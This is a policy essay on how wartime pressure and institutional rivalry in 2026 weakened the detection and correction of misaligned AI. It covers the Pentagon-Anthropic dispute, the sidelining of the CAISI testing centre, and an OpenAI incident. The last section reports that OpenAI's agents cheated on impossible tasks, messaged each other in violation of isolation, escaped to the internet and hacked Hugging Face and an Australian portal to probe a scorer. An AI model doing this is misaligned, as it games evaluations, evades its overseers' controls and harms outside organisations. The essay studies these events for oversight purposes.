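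While AI shares are still valuable, donors could reduce the danger cheaply by selling some of their shares and paying grants several years in advance. A research group with two years of salaries in the bank when FTX collapsed could have kept working through 2023 and most of 2024 without a new donor. Some Future Fund grantees had cash but still had to worry about clawbacks because their donor had gone bankrupt. A donor who has only become poorer can't normally demand back money a charity has already received.

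## War: the Manhattan Project and the Pentagon's use of AI in 2026

In wartime, governments usually spend heavily on any technology they think will help them win, but they also set deadlines that make safety work look like delay. The best-known precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Its managers dropped some precautions and insisted on others.

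### Shortcuts and safety margins in the Manhattan Project

At Hanford, in Washington State, reactors turned uranium into plutonium, and chemical plants then dissolved the uranium to extract the plutonium. This left a highly radioactive liquid, and nobody had time to develop a permanent way to store it. Crews buried 64 concrete tanks, each with a single steel lining, and operators filled them, expecting someone to find a better solution after the war. Operators also processed some fuel before it had cooled as long as planned, because the bomb's designers needed plutonium quickly. The shorter cooling time meant that far more radioactive iodine was released over the surrounding farms.

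General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, paid little attention to fallout until two physicists calculated in the spring of 1945 that the first bomb test, Trinity, could contaminate places where people lived. The army then sent monitoring teams into the New Mexico desert and kept soldiers with trucks ready for an evacuation. Nobody warned the residents before the explosion in July, and the army told the press that an ammunition store had blown up. Monitors measured high radiation about 20 miles away, but the army evacuated no one. The project's chief doctor, Stafford Warren, later recommended holding any similar test at least 150 miles from inhabited areas.

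The chemical company DuPont, which built and ran Hanford, was more careful with the reactors. Physicists in Chicago had designed a reactor with 1,500 channels for uranium fuel. DuPont's engineers, who were used to leaving a margin for the unexpected, added 504 more, and some of the physicists complained that this took extra time and materials. In September 1944 the first production reactor ran for some hours and then gradually shut down. The physicists traced the problem to xenon-135, a gas produced in the running reactor that absorbed the neutrons needed to keep it going. Only more fuel could overcome the xenon, and DuPont's extra channels had room for it. Without those channels, the project would probably have lost many months.

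Secrecy almost caused an accident at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where factories enriched uranium. The army had not told the staff how much enriched uranium they could safely keep in one place, and a visiting physicist found them storing it dangerously. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, sent the physicist Richard Feynman to insist that the army tell the staff the facts, and the army relented.

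The precautions that survived protected the production of the bomb. The leaking tanks and the fallout mostly threatened people outside the project, some of them years later. This is only one project, but the pattern makes sense, because a commander in a hurry will still accept a safeguard that keeps his own programme running. Commanders want AI systems that do what they are told, so they have a reason to look for misalignment, but less reason to look for a fault that would show up rarely or only after the war, or that would mainly hurt somebody else.

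The shortcuts and their effects also lasted beyond the war. Japan surrendered less than a year after the first reactor started, but the Cold War soon gave the United States a new reason to hurry. Hanford kept building single-lined tanks until 1964 and adding waste to them until 1980, although some were leaking by the late 1950s. The site first turned tank waste into glass for permanent storage in October 2025. That same year, Congress first offered compensation to people who had lived downwind of the Trinity test.

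### How the dispute with Anthropic began

In 2026 the Pentagon fought a war while arguing in public with Anthropic, whose Claude models it was using. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and in September it demanded the model for "all lawful uses". These dates come from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* notes that between those dates the department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million and accepted its restrictions.

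On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the Iran war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a strategy memo published under the Defense Department's new name (Department of War, 2026), he told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war". He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract within 180 days. Lawyers at Holland & Knight described his plans as a "wartime-speed" agenda in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

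Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Rosen takes this to mean he was willing to go ahead before safeguards were ready. Hegseth didn't define "alignment", so he may have meant agreement among the Pentagon's offices, not the behaviour of AI systems. Either way, officials could cite the sentence against anyone who asked for more time to test a model.

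By late February Anthropic had, by its own account, dropped all but two of its restrictions, the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. It argued that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights and that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the Pentagon's final offer and promised to help move the work to another supplier.

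The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a *supply chain risk*. Governments normally reserve this label for suppliers that a foreign adversary could use for sabotage or spying. Within hours of the announcement, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, as Duffy recounts in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The Pentagon confirmed the designation on 5 March.

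OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract on the evening of the ban. It accepted use for "any lawful purposes" but said it had secured prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract is not public. Duffy points out that OpenAI can enforce these limits only by ending the contract, which is roughly what Anthropic had thought it was free to do. OpenAI soon had to amend the agreement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted he had rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

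### Removing a model in the middle of a war

The military kept using Claude after the ban. Quartz cited a Wall Street Journal report that Claude had helped with intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations in the first strikes on Iran. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, declined to comment on specific systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described more ordinary uses, such as summarising documents and improving logistics (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*).

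Trump had given the military six months to stop using the model, and officials expected replacing it to take at least three months. By 10 September, after the deadline had passed, about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved elsewhere, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest was due to move by October.

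This is the most direct evidence from 2026 on how quickly a government can withdraw an AI model during a war. Removal took more than half a year, even though the president had ordered it, the defence secretary had called the company a danger to national security, and replacements were available. By 1 May, eight other companies, including Google and xAI, had agreed to supply AI for classified systems.

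The delay doesn't show how long an emergency withdrawal would take, because Trump chose the six-month deadline and nobody claimed that Claude was misbehaving. If it had been, commanders could have switched it off at once and worked without it. But Amodei said that troops should not lose important tools during major combat, so even Anthropic, whose model was being withdrawn, thought a sudden removal would be dangerous. A testing body that found signs of misalignment in a model used in a war would have to convince commanders that leaving it running was more dangerous than suddenly removing it.

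War also makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. A strike in Iran reportedly hit the wrong target and killed more than 150 schoolchildren. Observers asked whether AI had contributed, but according to Quartz, nobody outside the Pentagon knows.

### The courts, and who should decide

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one of the designations, writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Her final ruling and the one from the federal appeals court in Washington then reached opposite conclusions.

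| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence purchasing law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Outcome | Designation illegal | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Does the law require bad intent by the supplier? | Yes | No |
| Main finding | Officials punished Anthropic for its public criticism | Officials reasonably feared that Claude might not work when needed |

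The two rulings conflict less than they seem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals judges did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the 2018 law didn't require one. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would break its terms. Officials feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

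On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court for a rehearing, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case. The two sides had not settled by 20 November, when Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

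The Pentagon argues that Anthropic, unlike the government, is not elected. In its view, Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and a supplier that can veto a lawful use has taken over part of a commander's job. Michael complained on CNBC that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in Anthropic's petition, and the public record doesn't explain the difference.

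Anthropic argues that a developer may refuse to supply its product for a use it judges unsafe, particularly because it knows better than its customers where the product fails. A maker of bridge cable, for example, can refuse to sell it for use in a lift if it thinks the cable will snap. Amodei said that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave the company no say in operational decisions.

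Both arguments can be right, since the government can decide what is lawful and take its business elsewhere, and a developer can decline to sell. It is harder to settle what the government may do to a developer that declines, and here the Pentagon's position looks weaker. Ending the contract would have given it the freedom it wanted without barring every defence contractor from using Claude in military work. But the Pentagon had a reasonable worry about a model whose refusals its users couldn't predict. Duffy and Rosen both argue that neither contracts nor company policies should settle such questions, and Duffy wants Congress to set the limits.

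The dispute was about permitted uses, not tests for misalignment, and the Pentagon did not punish Anthropic for reporting a fault in its model. But the case affects our ability to correct misaligned AI because of how the government argued about access to the model. Lin found that Anthropic had no hidden way into Claude once the military had installed it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The appeals judges thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

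A developer would also use retraining and updates to repair a misaligned model. A military that treats these as a threat will want to limit the developer's access, and will then depend on its own staff to notice a failure and find its cause. OpenAI's contract is better in this respect because it reportedly puts the company's security-cleared engineers inside the Pentagon and keeps its models on cloud servers. The punishment might also make other companies slower to tell a military customer that a model isn't safe for some purpose, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

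### What changed in testing

The Pentagon had already cut many staff from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. The armed services have their own test teams, but this office sets policy and oversees the major programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 82 civilians and 12 military staff to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons.

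GAO examined the results a year later, as Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports. Civilian posts fell from an authorised 126 to 30, then recovered to 45 by September 2025. The office had overseen between 237 and 266 programmes for four years, but the number then fell from 265 to 173 in one year, partly because some programmes had finished testing or been cancelled. The remaining staff told GAO that they were covering more weapons, often outside their field, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. GAO found no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the old office would have caught.

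The office also removed its public reports in 2026, and now only people with a Pentagon identity card can read them. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a defence official said adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. This is a reasonable worry, but members of Congress objected that publication helps ensure the military fixes serious defects.

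These cuts came nine months before the Iran war, so the war didn't cause them. Hegseth wanted the military to run as if a war had already begun, and said in November 2025 that he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". A state can therefore give up safeguards before any fighting starts, and then have fewer testers when a war comes.

The January memo also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the blockers to remove, and said in a speech at SpaceX that "we are blowing up these barriers" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). The Pentagon's main rule on testing lethal autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is internal policy, not law, so the board could in principle waive it. The Pentagon seems to have published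 no list of what the board has waived, so it is impossible to judge how much testing has been lost.

The people responsible for the ethics and safety of military AI were short-handed too. By February 2026 the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts, according to a GAO finding reported in The Vanguard USA's *GAO*. Its working council of officials from across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said this was because they had been busy with other things, including guidance on generative AI. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to deal with the vacancies, but officials said they were unlikely to hire anyone during a reorganisation.

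None of these offices was set up to look for misalignment. Operational testers come closest, since they check whether a system behaves in the field as its designers intended. A model that had learned to act differently when tested would be a new version of a problem they know. The 30-day target for deploying new models makes their job harder, because it leaves no time to watch a system for three months first.

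### Computing power when the government is also the customer

Frontier models need enormous data centres, so computing power is one of the few physical things a government can use to control AI. Officials can count specialised chips, require companies to report large training runs and, in an emergency, cut the electricity to a dangerous system. These measures are easier to take when the government has no stake in what the computers are doing.

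War gives the government a very large stake in how computing power is allocated. Hegseth's strategy calls for much more of it for the military, and he told the audience at SpaceX that Trump had ordered data centres built on military land. The Defense Production Act also lets the government require companies to fill defence orders before others. A few days before he called Anthropic a threat, Hegseth proposed using the act to compel the company to supply its technology. If officials used the act to reserve computing power in a major war, safety researchers would have to compete with intelligence analysts and weapons designers for whatever was left. Safety researchers need a lot of computing power because looking for rare misbehaviour means running a model many thousands of times. Even in peacetime, OpenAI's team for controlling advanced AI had trouble getting computing power, although the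 company had promised it a fifth.

The larger problem is that the officials who could restrict a model would also be relying on it. A regulator who learns that a commercial chatbot is deceiving its testers can take it off the market, and the company bears most of the loss. If a model that plans air strikes did the same, a defence secretary would have to give up part of his own campaign to withdraw it. He would also have to decide based on a warning that few outsiders could check, since the model, its logs and the data centre might all be classified. The law provides little outside oversight. The EU's AI Act excludes military uses, and under an American executive order of June 2026 the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, runs the voluntary testing of models before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military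 Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

State control could also make correction easier. Responders to an AI failure would normally have to deal with data centres that belong to many owners, while a government that had taken over the largest ones could shut them down with a single order, as Groves could have closed Hanford. But a government whose enemy was also racing to use AI would be very reluctant to give that order, because the enemy would be unlikely to agree to stop at the same time or to let inspectors check.

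The Manhattan Project's successors had the same conflict of interest for decades. In 1947 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the project's plants. It made plutonium for the Cold War and also judged whether its own plants were safe. Outside regulators gained real power over Hanford's waste only in 1989, when the Department of Energy signed a clean-up agreement with the EPA and Washington State. By then the reactors had stopped making plutonium, so the regulators' demands no longer threatened weapons production.

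## Cyber-capable models in 2026 and the sidelining of the US testing centre

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. Senior officials feared that an adversary with such a model could attack banks, critical infrastructure or government agencies. That would be misuse, in which a model does what its user wants, rather than misalignment. Over the next seven months CAISI, the main federal body that tests frontier models, lost two directors and stopped publishing its findings. Alarm over hacking could have diverted the government from its work on misaligned AI, much as alarm over terrorism after 2001 led the FBI to move agents off bank fraud.

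### Seven months at CAISI

CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job in April after four days. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's science office in Trump's first term. In May White House officials told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The officials were still drafting an executive order on the same subject.

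Some officials had compared the oversight planned in that order to an "FDA for AI" (Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). David Sacks, an investor who had been the White House's AI adviser until March, feared that a voluntary review would become compulsory in practice and persuaded Trump to delay signing it (The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*).

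Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. It invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, down from 90 in the May draft, and it rules out compulsory licensing. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency design the process, while Commerce has only a consulting role.

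Within days, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable 5, Anthropic's other leading model. The controls concerned foreign access, but Anthropic took both models offline for all users. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Mythos or Fable a few days earlier, with little effect on the decision. Fall then held technical meetings with the company, and after nearly three weeks Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls.

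Fall resigned in July, and nobody has said publicly why. The Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but in November the head of CAISI's parent institute was still filling in. The administration had by then renamed the centre again, with a name ending in "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials said its staff now also had to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026)).

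### A small budget before and after the alarm

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each budget year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. So the alarm over Mythos didn't lead Congress to cut the centre's budget or to raise it quickly. A loan from a government technology fund added about $5 million in 2026.

UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding according to Transformer, and about eight times according to the Associated Press. The estimates probably differ because Transformer counts the loan. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. Even with more than three times the staff, UK AISI has more money per person for salaries and computing.

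Salaries matter because testers can earn far more at an AI company. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made this point at a House hearing in July and said that CAISI could use more resources. A House committee had already voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but Transformer reports that a House rule on spending ceilings kept the figure at $20 million.

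CAISI had little money, no law set out its duties, and no company or agency had to follow its advice. These were latent conditions in James Reason's sense, and they did little visible harm until powerful officials wanted to control testing.

### Hacking, Anthropic or rivalry

Alarm about hacking changed what officials wanted from testing. The June order directs the security agencies to develop classified benchmarks of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and those benchmarks set the threshold for the 30-day review. A model that deceived its users but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review.

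But the alarm doesn't explain why officials pushed CAISI aside. The centre already tested for cyber and biological dangers, so somebody who cared only about hacking would have had good reason to give it more work. There is also no sign that managers moved its staff from misalignment to cyber testing. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was carrying on with its testing and research. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*. A quiet shift is still possible, because the public record doesn't show how the centre divides its time.

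The administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which began over the Pentagon's use of Claude, is the best explanation for Burns's removal. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House forced him out when it realised he had worked for the company. The Commerce Department said it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still joining, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The Post's version has more support, because the Wall Street Journal also reported that the White House had abruptly asked him to resign.

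Bad feeling probably played some part in the export controls too. The White House said it imposed them because Anthropic had made Mythos available to an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source familiar with the administration's thinking also complained that Anthropic didn't know how to talk to it.

The quarrel explains little else. The announcement that CAISI had to delete was about three other companies. Fall had spent most of his career in government and had no known connection with Anthropic, yet he had little influence either. CAISI's reports stopped in early June, just as relations between Anthropic and the White House seemed to be improving, according to ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*.

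Rivalry between officials fits the halt to publication better. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others were annoyed that the order seemed to tell a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. A national security memo published around the same time discussed AI threats and mentioned security officials but not CAISI. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the Commerce Department was taking part but CAISI was not.

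Some evidence counts against a simple takeover. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, found that the signed order added the commerce secretary to the list of people the security agencies must consult. In about April, Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials, Cairncross and Kratsios, to help manage CAISI, and Kratsios supported more money for it. That account comes from a senior Commerce official, via The Information and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and Lutnick may have made the offer because he was losing the fight over CAISI.

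I think rivalry explains most of what happened to CAISI after April, and the rivals cared about the office because of the alarm over Mythos. Until a model could plausibly break into banks, few senior officials had a reason to fight over an office with a $10 million budget. Nobody has shown that the alarm displaced CAISI's work on misalignment.

The damage was mainly to the third step of correction, convincing those in charge. If CAISI's testers caught a model deceiving them, they could still tell the officials above them, but they could no longer publish the finding. Outside scientists therefore could not confirm it, and voters could not press for a response.

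The White House replaced Cairncross in November with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. If Cairncross's ambitions were the main obstacle, CAISI's reports may reappear. If they don't, a wider preference for secrecy is the more likely cause.

### Britain's institute after its change of name

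Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, more than a year before Mythos. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name that year.

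UK AISI's published work suggests that its misalignment research grew, although it could easily have been cut back as the work on bias was. The institute's May 2025 research agenda covered cyber misuse, dangerous science, alignment and *control*, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. That summer the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, with £15 million from the government and its partners. The fund had reached £27 million by February 2026. UK AISI's staff also published tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers, and of whether people can detect a model that deliberately does badly in an evaluation.

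This evidence mostly predates Mythos, so it can't show whether the growth continued after ministers became worried about hacking. A fund for outsiders also reveals little about the work of the institute's own testers.

UK AISI has no legal power over developers either, yet Transformer thinks it has more influence within its own government than CAISI has within the US government. The reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have reported some privately. UK AISI also has better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Its ties to security officials helped it, while CAISI had to compete with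 security officials in Washington.

That makes UK AISI a possible backup for CAISI. The two institutes have an agreement to share research and testing. But an order like the one in June, which restricted foreign access to a model, would also shut out British testers unless officials made an exception. New York State began its own testing programme in November with more than 80 scientists, but they can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. So they could not examine a model before its release.

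### Where developers found the people

AI companies have many more engineers than a testing centre does. Anthropic says that in August 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If they would otherwise have been building features, the move took time from product development, not alignment research. Some alignment researchers may also have spent the summer on security. Other developers don't seem to have published comparable numbers.

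Some security work also helps against misalignment. Limits on how much data can leave a company's network make it harder for a thief to steal a model's weights and for the model to copy itself out. Security engineers would be less useful for finding out why a model had misbehaved.

CAISI has no product engineers to reassign, so if ministers or White House officials want more cyber testing next month, it has to move staff from its other work or hire them from companies that pay much better.

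### Stronger powers in the hands of security officials

One could also read 2026 as the year the US government gained real power over frontier models. CAISI was already evaluating these models before release, but the June order brought in agencies with far more money and access to secrets. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, overlooks CAISI's work when it describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with such evaluations. The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Stephanie Sy and Jackson Hudgins of PBS called the forced shutdown of Anthropic's model unprecedented.

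This is good news for the last step of correction, which is acting on a decision. The export controls took two leading models off the market within days, while the Pentagon needed more than half a year to stop using Claude. A government that decided to withdraw a misaligned model would have a method that has worked once, at least with a developer willing to comply.

The method depends on the quality of the information it uses. Transformer attributes the June decision to a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. In addition, the agencies that now run the testing are not looking for misalignment.

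Secrecy is harder to judge. A detailed public report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals, so there is a case for classifying some results. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. A warning from inside the White House would reach the president sooner, but if his advisers chose to ignore it, fewer people outside would know about it.

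By the autumn the administration was paying some attention to misalignment again, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. In September several companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, promising to let independent auditors assess whether their AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Such an assessment would be close to a test for misalignment. But the administration has not explained how it will check that the companies comply, and Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax.

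Congress could add misalignment to the government's reviews with fairly little extra work. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced on 10 November, that would make NSA review compulsory and extend it to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Developers would have to hand over the model and information about its training and safety tests for at least 30 days. Testing for misalignment requires much the same access, and CAISI already has staff who could do it. They would need to work quickly, because the bill lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline.

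## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the few people able to investigate it

In July 2026, while officials in Washington were deciding who should test AI models, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a hacking test inside OpenAI. Nobody had told them to attack an outside company, but some of their tasks were impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat.

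No war, pandemic or financial crash had weakened OpenAI before the breach, so the incident gives an idea of how long it takes to notice a misaligned system and find the cause when the people responsible still have money and staff.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about the hacking test. Staff investigated and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared server, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. The responders repaired the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

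The people leading that repair didn't know about the agents' messages or didn't see why they mattered. They fixed the security flaw they had found, but the agents were just as inclined to cheat as before and had found another way onto the internet by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. More experts might not have helped, since OpenAI already employed people who had seen the behaviour, but what they knew didn't reach those who could have stopped the tests.

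The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after another internal alarm.

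### A breach that nobody noticed

An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending had already got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this only while reviewing old training records after the Hugging Face attack.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
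|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11 July | 18 June |
| Owner noticed | About 13 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI linked it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the owner | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | Late September |

OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the attack began, and took 12 weeks to tell Australia. Hugging Face had good monitoring and had already published an account of the attack, which OpenAI could compare with its records. The Australian agency had noticed nothing. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

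OpenAI knew for the last four of the 12 weeks. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. It then wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found the message the following afternoon. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, using documents the government released in November. Security staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told the institute. The agency's security chief replied that staff had first focused on verifying the problem and limiting the damage.

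So security staff responded first in both countries, and they treated the event as an ordinary intrusion. That is a sensible first reaction, but it doesn't show whether the same system will do something similar elsewhere. During a war or a wave of cyberattacks, an email about a low-impact flaw in a statistics website could easily have gone unanswered for months.

OpenAI has since become faster at reporting incidents. It now monitors models in real time during training, and Kwon said this had let it report another incident to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

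### Three investigators and six days

OpenAI (2026) announced in late July that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping it determine what the agents had done inside the two companies' networks. OpenAI turned to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their joint report and OpenAI's came out on 26 August, six weeks after the attack. The reports are 91 and 37 pages long, respectively, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

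METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many already had the answers to their tasks but believed that an automated scorer would check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without the attack.

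The investigators got most of what they asked for. They could read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. But for the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a much broader search, and the investigators revised their report substantially. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, its account would have been much less complete.

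Other limits remained. The investigators could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had locked it away, even from its own researchers. They had no direct access to the company's systems. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from the report. They also agreed not to investigate several matters:

- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern
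- whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs would work

Outsiders established what the agents did and what reasons they gave, but only OpenAI has explained why the model behaved that way. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. This is plausible, but nobody outside the company has checked it. METR thinks a full independent investigation, including the root cause, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Germany's air accident investigators took almost two years to investigate the Überlingen collision, with legal powers that METR doesn't have.

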